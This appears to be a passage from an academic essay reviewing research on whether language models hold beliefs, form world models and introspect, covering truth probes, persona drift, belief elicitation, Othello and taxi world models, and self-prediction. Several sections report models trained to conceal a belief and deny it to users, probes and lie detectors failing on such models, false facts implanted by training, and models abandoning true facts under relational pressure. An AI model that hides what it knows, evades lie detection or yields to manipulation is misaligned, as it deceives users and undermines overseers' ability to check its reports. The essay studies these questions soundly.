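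Newer probes still have trouble with statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The model read these statements without writing out its working, so in some cases it may not have reached an answer, and there would have been no belief to detect. But this doesn't explain the failure on lists of cities, because a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 on other lists of five, which shows that the information was present in a form the first probe couldn't read.

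The results also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction that separated true from false was almost unrelated to the one found without the question. All four models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the successes and failures. Ying and colleagues found that models have a general truth direction, which works across many subjects, and separate ones for particular subjects. Editing the subject-specific directions changed the models' behaviour more effectively than editing the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what a model writes. If so, the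 general direction would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition but fail their use condition.

### Conversations and personas

These studies all applied probes to isolated statements, but people mostly use models in conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied what happens to a truth direction as a conversation goes on. They trained probes on yes-or-no questions put to Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some of the questions followed an instruction to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the probes would learn which answer was factual rather than which one the model was about to give.

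They then replayed conversations written in advance, as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the assistant talks about its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly, counting a denial of conscious experience as correct.

| Questions | Before any conversation | After the relevant conversation |
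|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The internal readings changed in the same way. The probe still classified general science correctly, but on the topic of the conversation it now classified false answers as factual and true ones as non-factual. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed somewhat less than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version hardly changed, so the more capable models were less stable in this respect.

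Another experiment suggests that the model had not changed its mind. Lampinen and colleagues asked a large language model to write a debate between two copies of an AI system, one arguing that it was conscious and the other that it was not, and then had Gemma process both parts. The probe readings flipped when the speaker changed. Someone who had been persuaded would not revert whenever the other side spoke. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing roles, and that its underlying knowledge had probably not changed. Stories that were clearly fiction affected the readings much less than conversations in which the assistant itself made the claims. The study covers only a few conversations, and it did not establish that the states the probes measured had caused the answers.

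Role play also causes problems for probes designed to catch lies. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist, a probe could flag the falsehoods, or it could track what the character believes and flag nothing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses by three models playing characters with false beliefs. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers by the same character. Andreas's small network represented the type of author it was imitating, and these results suggest that a probe meant to detect a chatbot's beliefs may similarly detect the beliefs of a character the chatbot is playing.

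### Degrees of belief inferred from answers

Researchers can also look for stability in a model's behavior, without reading its activations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

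For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that behind all 16 answers lay one degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. When the model states a probability, the statement should be close to z, with some random error. When it makes a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes should rise with z:

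logit P(yes) = a + b · logit(z), with b > 0

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate for each prompt. In an invented example, a is 5.5 and b is 4 for the decision to screen a patient. The model recommends screening about 4% of the time if z is 0.10 and about 89% of the time if z is 0.30. The tipping point is a z of about 0.20.

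Smolin and Wilder tested whether z, inferred from some answers, predicts the others. They inferred it from the three probability questions to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Of the nine models they tested, the most capable scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

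Smolin and Wilder's formula also predicted the most capable models' decisions accurately when they fitted it to two domains and applied it to the third. Asking these models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

Weaker models were more sensitive to how a choice was presented. Screening a patient whenever the risk is at least one in three is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. Yet weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the choice was presented as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison, showed little of this effect.

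These results are good evidence that capable models assess cases consistently, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question. They are weaker evidence of belief. A risk calculator that computed a score from a patient's age and blood pressure and compared it with a threshold would pass the test perfectly, and few people would say it believed anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

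They also examined when the degree of belief forms. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This suggests that the degree of belief forms partly in the chain of thought rather than being fully fixed beforehand, so the model may give a different probability in another conversation about the same patient.

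### Models under pressure

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of their views, which Smolin and Wilder did not do. Sokol and colleagues challenged five facts: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They chose facts that many others depend on, although they admit that the one about Madrid is more peripheral. A core belief in their sense should survive a challenge that its holder can't answer, as long as the challenge contains no evidence against the belief itself.

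They applied four kinds of pressure. In relational prompts, they appealed to friendship or partnership and asked the model to trust the user over its training data. In epistemic prompts, they argued that the model had no real knowledge, only patterns from data it could not check. In the third kind, they used the model's earlier concessions against it, and in the fourth, they criticised its habits of argument instead of discussing the fact. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgment, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the fact.

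All eight tested models that were available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave way under relational pressure alone, typically within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model, asked to take a risk "just between us", replied that it had nothing left to hide behind and that the Earth was flat. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship and pointed out the manipulation. These models gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything, or after the researchers described their rhetorical habits back to them.

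Sokol and colleagues ran each test five times and recorded whether any run succeeded, so a model that yielded once counts the same as one that yielded every time. They also treat suspending judgment about arithmetic, which some philosophers do in seminars, the same as asserting that 2 + 2 = 5.

The experiment shows what the models wrote about each fact, but not whether they acted accordingly. A model that wrote 2 + 2 = 5 might still have added up a bill correctly. It may only have been going along with the user, although the prompts told it not to pretend. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that these particular facts did not function as core beliefs under these conditions. The models could still have ordinary beliefs, which people give up all the time. A man who believes that his friend lives in Germany can drop that belief as soon as someone tells him she has moved.

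### Implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested stability by giving a model new beliefs and measuring how deeply it held them. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to obvious nonsense, and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the network, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the claim as established fact.

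They first checked whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. For the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models that had received the prompt or the documents generally relied on the false claim in these tasks, while directly edited models mostly did not.

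They then challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, telling it to reason from first principles, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only received a prompt often abandoned the claim. Those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Letting a second model, Qwen3-32B, reason longer before answering made almost no difference.

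The method was less successful with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The model hardly had a settled belief in the law, although a person might respond the same way after learning a formula without thinking it through.

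Probes gave similar results. Standard truth probes marked most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or from a prompt, even though models often dropped the prompted ones when challenged. A positive reading therefore doesn't show that a claim is deeply held. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes still detected most of the falsehoods, but missed the most plausible ones that came from documents. Detecting a falsehood doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieved it, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have responded to those words.

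Implanted facts are useful for studying explanations because researchers know where they came from. Suppose the original model sets the smart oven to 350°F, while the retrained model sets it to 450°F and explains that cakes bake at that temperature. The explanation then cites the implanted fact that changed the setting.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) trained models to hide what they had learned. Some of the 13 models learned to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and to deny it. When a user asked one of them to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, which marks the speaker's gender, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the user was female and used the feminine form. When the user asked directly about their gender, the model again wrote this in its chain of thought but answered that it had no information about it. The training also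 affected tasks it had not covered.

This is close to what the argument from belief requires for an unfaithful explanation. The model acts on a piece of information, writes in its chain of thought that it has the information, and then tells the user that it doesn't. A critic can still deny that the information amounts to a belief, but would have to explain why it guides both translation and conversation.

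Cooney and colleagues built these models to test lie detectors. Three detectors that rely on activations or token probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the underlying models to lie. Their median accuracy fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Another language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose chains of thought revealed the hidden belief. Proving that a model is lying requires some way of knowing what it believes, and Cooney and colleagues consider this circularity hard to escape. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about models' beliefs.

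### How much stability faithfulness needs

People sometimes change their answers under pressure or when a question is reworded, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a believer never do so. Smolin and Wilder point out that people, too, are swayed by framing, contradict themselves and violate the laws of probability. People may protect their core beliefs better than models do. Research cited by Sokol and colleagues describes people inventing excuses, or dismissing an argument they can't answer, to avoid giving up such beliefs. But Sokol and colleagues did not try their prompts on people, so we don't know whether people would hold out longer than models.

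A fairer standard is that a belief-like state should persist through changes irrelevant to its truth and yield to good evidence. Capable models do well at keeping their answers when only the wording changes, but less well when a user pressures them or draws them into a role. The retrained Llama models had trouble yielding to good evidence. They defended false claims against sound objections, so resistance to objections is not in itself a sign of belief.

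Faithfulness requires less stability than this. The driver's explanation of why she left the motorway has to match what she believed when she turned off, whether or not a friend later talks her out of that belief. Similarly, a model that abandons a position after eight turns of pressure may still have explained its first answer faithfully.

Some hold that faithfulness requires belief. On this view, if irrelevant changes of wording moved a model's verdict on a case as much as changes to the facts did, its explanation could be neither faithful nor unfaithful, because the model would have no particular belief for it to match. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, such a model would have a concordance near 0.5, and the capable models were far above that. On the process view, even an erratic model could explain itself faithfully, by saying that its verdict had depended on the wording.

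Lesser instability can still make an explanation wrong. If the model takes on a new role later in the conversation, it may explain its earlier answer from that role's point of view. If the user asks for the explanation in a new conversation, the model may reason its way to a different degree of belief and justify that one instead. An explanation is more likely to match the belief behind an answer if the user asks for it in the same conversation, right after the answer.

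## Evidence on whether models form expectations and detect their failure

Premise 4 of the argument from belief also denies that language models have world models, or expectations they can compare with what happens. Critics accept that language models predict tokens, but deny that these predictions are about the world or that the models detect when a prediction fails.

### What next-token prediction supplies

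The surprisal of a token measures how unexpected it is after the text that precedes it:

surprisal = −log₂ p

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" comes next, the surprisal is 0.15 bits. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The entropy of a prediction is the expected surprisal of the next token. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

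Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses surprisal to find which point on a rating scale a model favours, and warns that a model is "surprised" only in this mathematical sense. Anyone can calculate a token's surprisal from its probability, so a high value doesn't show that anything in the model reacted to the token.

People who say that models respond to surprise may mean any of three things. One is the error signal in training. A program outside the model calculates the surprisal of each token in the training text and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The model never receives this figure, and its parameters do not change in ordinary use.

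Another possible sign that a model has detected a failed expectation is a change in its later predictions. If a realistic novel mentions a dragon, a model will then give words such as "fire" and "sword" a higher probability. But it might do the same if the dragon had been likely, so the change may be a response to the dragon rather than to the failed prediction. The last possible sign is an internal state that represents the mismatch between the prediction and the text.

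In Davidson's example, a man who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none must have a state that registers the mismatch. Sutton requires a model to predict how the world will respond and to change when its predictions fail. The error signal in training doesn't meet Davidson's requirement, because the training program, not the model, compares the prediction with the actual token. It doesn't meet Sutton's either, because that token is not the world's response to anything the model did.

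### A board that nobody showed the network

The best-known evidence for world models comes from small networks that learn a single game or task. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced one of these, Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves. Probes that read the board from its activations got 1.7% of squares wrong. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports an error rate of 26.2% for probes trained on a network with random weights, so the lower error depended on what Othello-GPT had learned.

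Those probes were fairly complex, and simpler ones failed when researchers trained them to label squares as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead represents squares as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Simple probes worked well with these labels. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers trained it to look for the wrong description.

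The new labels also made it easier to edit the network's internal representation of the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers only had to shift an empty square towards "mine" in that representation, and the predicted moves changed to match. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extended the research to seven kinds of model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also found evidence of a learned board.

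Many processes, unlike a game of Othello, have a state that nobody can observe directly. Suppose someone tosses a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. After one head, the probability that it is two-headed is 2/3. This rises to 4/5 after a second head and falls to zero after any tail. Mathematicians call such a probability distribution over hidden states a belief state, because it summarises what an ideal observer would infer from the evidence so far.

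In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on symbols from processes with hidden states. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal, a pattern whose details repeat at ever smaller scales. The network's activations, projected onto a plane, closely matched the predicted fractal.

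Learning to predict the next symbol can therefore lead a network to track the probabilities of things it never observes, and to revise them as evidence arrives. Sutton said imitation could not provide this, though the result comes from a very simple world. But having a "belief state" does not show that the network meets Davidson's condition. The observer of the coin applies the same formula after every toss, and can do so without marking any result as contrary to expectation.

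### Taxi rides and planets

Othello-GPT almost always predicts legal moves, but this alone would be weak evidence that it represents the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show why in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A move is legal unless its column is full, so a program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking anything.

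They then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always predicted legal turns, and 97% of the routes one network wrote were the shortest possible. To test for a world model, the researchers took two partial rides that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. A network that tracks the taxi's position should allow the same continuations after both. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

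They concluded from their results that the networks had no coherent map of Manhattan. When they reconstructed a street map from the routes of even the best network on these tests, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside this network and the other two. The table combines both sets of results. The last column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann et al. could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time.

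| Routes in the training data | Same-intersection score (best is 1) | Valid routes when detours replaced 75% of turns | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes after random changes to street lengths | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% |

The network that had learned from random wandering had an accurate map and used it. In 200 test scenes, Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to move the taxi's represented position to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. The network output the turn that would have reached the destination from there in 93% of the scenes with the edit and in none without it.

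Its mistakes had another cause. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another can take over. The network's map is still good, but it then represents the wrong location on it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

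This defence doesn't apply to the network trained on shortest routes, which wrote excellent directions even though its activations reliably distinguished few of the intersections. A network can therefore perform well without an accurate map, or poorly despite having one, so behaviour alone may mislead us about whether it has one. All three networks learned by predicting the next token, so knowing that a model was trained this way isn't enough to tell whether it has a world model.

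In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formulas they found did not resemble this law and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a single mass.

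Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute this failure to the set-up. The earlier researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random code, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it had only partly succeeded. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. A network given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler had, while one given only the most recent positions developed representations of Newton's forces.

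### World models in language models

Language models learn from text about all kinds of subjects, so success in one small world doesn't show that they have a reliable model of the real one. In Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues determined the answer. When two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it should have accepted the same further clues after each set, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this test.

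GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer tests still find weaknesses. *World Agent* (2026) asked eight models to track a changing world as a story unfolded and predict what would happen next from partial information. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was worst at checking causal relations. According to *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), earlier researchers found pre-trained models poor at predicting what an action would do and whether it was possible. Training can help, since models partly recovered the rules after further training on carefully chosen planning problems.

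These failures are a reason to distrust the models' predictions, but they give limited support to premise 4. A man who gets lost in his own city still has beliefs about its streets, even if they don't form a coherent map. To believe that the road ahead is blocked, he needs a representation of that road and some idea of what follows if it is blocked, and many people would also fail a much stricter standard.

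### Plans and reactions to unexpected words

A model can also have expectations about its own text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude wrote rhyming verse, it chose the last word of a line before writing the words that lead up to it. So a model that produces one token at a time can still plan text it has yet to write, and experimenters can try to disrupt that plan.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave open-ended requests to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a version of Llama with further training as an assistant. One request was to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Over 50 runs, the model tended to choose the same topic much more often than the pre-trained version did, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before it wrote its first word.

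The researchers then started the model's answer with the words "Haggis is". The entropy of the model's predictions was fairly low when the user had asked about haggis and higher when the user had asked only for some food. The same happened with all seven other subjects, such as sports and inventions. The pre-trained version showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had not already settled on an answer and the opening words narrowed the possibilities.

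In another experiment, G. and Lindsey kept the text fixed, added one token that was more or less likely, and measured how the model's uncertainty about the next one changed. The results roughly fitted the equation

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

where H is the entropy before the new token, S is the new token's surprisal, ΔH is the resulting change in entropy, and a and β are constants estimated from the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 2 bits, S is 6 bits, a is 0.1 and β is zero. The right-hand side is then 0.2, so the entropy rises by 20%, to 2.4 bits. The model becomes less certain after a token that was more surprising than it should have expected on average.

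This could still have been a reaction to the words themselves, but G. and Lindsey also found patterns of activation that tracked the surprisal of the latest token. With the text unchanged, pushing the activations towards the pattern for high surprisal made the model less certain, and pushing them the other way made it more certain. The model can represent surprisal because, when it reads a token, it can also draw on the states from which it had predicted that token. So the model does more than the bare observer of the coin, because it represents how unlikely the token was, and this affects what it predicts next.

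Other researchers have looked for similar signals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that become more active when a model solves a mathematics problem after starting with low confidence, and less active when it starts confidently and then makes a mistake. *In Machina N400* (2025) is named after a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word that makes no sense in its sentence. It examines at which layers of a language model a comparable violation can be detected from the model's internal activity. Detecting a signal this way is weaker evidence than G. and Lindsey's, because the model may not use the signal.

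None of this amounts to surprise in Davidson's sense. A thermostat registers and acts on the difference between its set temperature and the room's without being aware that anything was wrong. A critic could say the same of a model that becomes less certain after an odd word. This would be harder to say of a model that could tell when a word was not the one it had intended.

### Words that a model disowns

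Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several Claude models form expectations and detect when those expectations fail. A model reads a sentence and must give the first word that comes to mind. The researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer, then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically replies that it was an accident.

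The model might disown the word "bread" just by rereading the conversation and seeing that it doesn't fit. To test whether an earlier internal state also matters, Lindsey extracted the activation pattern that represents bread and added it to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced answer. The model then often accepted the word as its own. In one case it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from it because it was too strange.

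Lindsey repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words and added controls. He planted an unrelated concept to test whether any interference would make the model accept the word. Planting the right concept only after the forced answer did not have the same effect, so the effect depended on the concept being there beforehand. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the planted concept had changed what it read.

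This is the closest known analogue of belief comparison in a language model. The man with the empty pocket expected a coin, found none and recognised the mismatch. The model seems to have a representation of what it was about to output, detects a different word in its place and reports a mistake. When Lindsey changed the earlier representation but left the word alone, the model's verdict changed, so the verdict did not depend only on the visible text.

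The analogy has limits. The experiment doesn't show what the model compares with the forced word. It may consult a stored intention, or it may work out anew what it would have said, using its altered representation of the sentence. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between these two. Also, the mismatch concerns the model's own words, whereas the coin is part of the outside world. This difference matters less for faithfulness, because explaining oneself also requires knowing what one meant to do.

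G. and Lindsey studied the comparison more closely in Llama. They asked the model to answer a question and then report whether someone else had supplied the start of its answer. After it had answered, they replaced the intermediate results stored for the question with those for a different question. For example, after the model freely chose a food, they might replace the stored results with those for a question about haggis. On all eight topics, they could make the model wrongly report that someone had supplied its opening words.

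In the reverse test, they did supply the opening words, but swapped in the stored results of a question that matched them. The probability that the model would report the interference fell below 1% in four of the five subjects and to 16% in the fifth. G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that the model stores its intention along with the question and compares it with the answer when someone asks. But the swapped results also carry the new question, so it is hard to exclude the simpler explanation that the model detected only that an answer about pizza doesn't fit a question about haggis.

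Whichever explanation is right, the patterns that track surprisal played no part in the model's report. G. and Lindsey separated the effect of the swap into a part that ran through those patterns and a part that did not, and only the second part changed the verdict. We assume that the man who says he is surprised to find no coin is reporting the surprise that stopped him. Llama's statement that its opening words were not its own comes from a separate comparison it makes when it has to answer, not from the state that had made it less certain while it was writing.

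### How often models notice

Lindsey stresses that models' awareness of their own states is highly unreliable. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models detect inserted text, without planting any concepts. They asked each model simple preference questions, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then inserted text favouring the other choice into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn of the conversation.

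Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were. It never denied writing text that the researchers had left alone, so its denials were reliable in this test. When the researchers asked in the way that worked best, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

A model can correctly answer whether a text is its own without comparing the text with an intention, just as a person can recognise that a note is not in her handwriting without remembering what she wrote. Wang and colleagues found that whether models disowned a text depended mainly on mismatches of style. In some transcripts of programming work, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags, which Opus 4.5 cited as evidence that the messages were not its own. When the researchers removed the tags, its answers changed substantially.

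GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the work, including most of its own successes. These results show that a model's statement that it did or didn't mean something is poor evidence unless researchers have controlled for such cues. They don't undermine Lindsey's experiment, because the forced word stayed the same and only the planted concept changed.

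### Agents that revise their plans

Sutton mainly demanded predictions about the world, and agents that use tools are the best candidates for making them. In the interview with Patel, he described knowledge as being about what will happen after an action, which an agent can test by taking the action and comparing the result with its prediction. He objected that a model in conversation gets no feedback about the right thing to say. An agent that edits a program and runs it does get feedback, because the program either works or doesn't.

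Some agents also predict the results of their actions explicitly. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, in which a language model writes out what would probably happen after each possible action on a web page before choosing one. This worked substantially better than reacting to each page as it came. The predictions became much less accurate as the model looked further ahead, but they could be proved wrong by how the website actually responded.

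Sutton also required the system to change because something unexpected had happened. An agent that rewrites its code after reading an error message changes because of what happened, but it may not have expected anything different. In the text that models learn from, corrections usually follow error messages, so the agent could have learned to correct code after an error without predicting that the code would work.

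A better experiment would use a result that is a problem only for an agent that expected something else. For example, programmers often write a test for a feature before they write the feature, and run it to make sure that it fails. If it passes, the test is probably faulty. An agent that merely reacts to errors would carry on after a pass, but one that expected the test to fail, and compared this with the result, would stop and check the test. As in Lindsey's experiment, researchers could keep the result the same and change what the agent had reason to expect.

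An agent that stopped to check would meet Sutton's requirement of responding to the unexpected without any change to its weights, because the revised plan would be in the text and activations of the current session. The agent would not meet his requirement of continual learning, since its next session would start from the same weights, although it could leave itself a note. But the case of the man with amnesia suggests that belief doesn't require lasting change.

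It is less clear how well agents keep track of their own intentions over a long task. G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts, and they don't know what happens when a model's own text alternates with files and tool output. They point out that pre-training gives a model no reason to predict the consequences of its outputs, because it never sees any. In the OLMo-3 family, the pre-trained model showed essentially no sign of recognising its own text. The first signs appeared after it had trained on examples of an assistant's answers but before it learned from the results of its own attempts, so practice at acting was not necessary for this recognition to emerge.

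Even an agent that forms expectations can explain its actions incorrectly. It might say that it rewrote a function because a test had failed unexpectedly, when it would have rewritten it anyway because the user had asked for shorter code.

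## Evidence on whether models consult their own states when they explain themselves

A model could have beliefs, and expectations that can turn out wrong, without drawing on them when it explains itself. Similarly, a driver might say she left the motorway because of a jam when she actually left to get petrol. Psychologists studied this problem in people long before anyone studied it in language models.

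### People who give the wrong reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when interviewers raised the possibility. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their view, people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by judging what usually causes such behaviour, and they are right when the usual cause happens to be the actual one.

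Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes they said people can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that its participants had access to what had influenced them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking survey misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softer may be reporting her judgment correctly, even if she can't tell that the pair's position led her to make it.

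This defence is harder to apply to the experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The experimenters showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about 26% when later suspicions were included. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations showed as much emotion, detail and confidence as those for real choices.

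In a later experiment, people also failed to notice most swaps of jams and teas. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, linked this "choice blindness" to Nisbett and Wilson's work. They thought no empirical research programme was continuing that work. In the photograph experiment, the experimenter had asked participants why they made their choice, and earrings on the woman they hadn't chosen can't have been the reason, even if participants were describing what they now liked about the photograph in their hand.

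All these people had beliefs, so having beliefs does not guarantee a faithful explanation. A critic therefore can't infer from a model's bad explanations that it has no beliefs. The survey also counts against Sarkar's claim that an explainer without access to a process can't even describe it inaccurately, because the shoppers had no access to the effect of position and were still wrong to deny it.

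### Whether models predict themselves better than others do

If a model has access to its own states, it might predict its behaviour better than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* with questions such as what the second character of a model's answer would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

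At first the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. The table shows how often the trained models were right on sets of prompts they had not seen in training.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
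|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap, since its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. After this training, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour only 21.7%.

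They suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then identifying the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed with longer outputs, such as when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Self-simulation would also be of limited use for explanations, because it would reveal what a model would answer but not why.

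One of the negative results is more relevant to explanations. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether something in the conversation, such as a user asking "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. So Llama showed no advantage in predicting what influences its own answers.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) offer a simpler explanation of the positive results. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so it could predict itself better without any special access, just as an identical twin may predict someone better than a stranger can. To control for this, they tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

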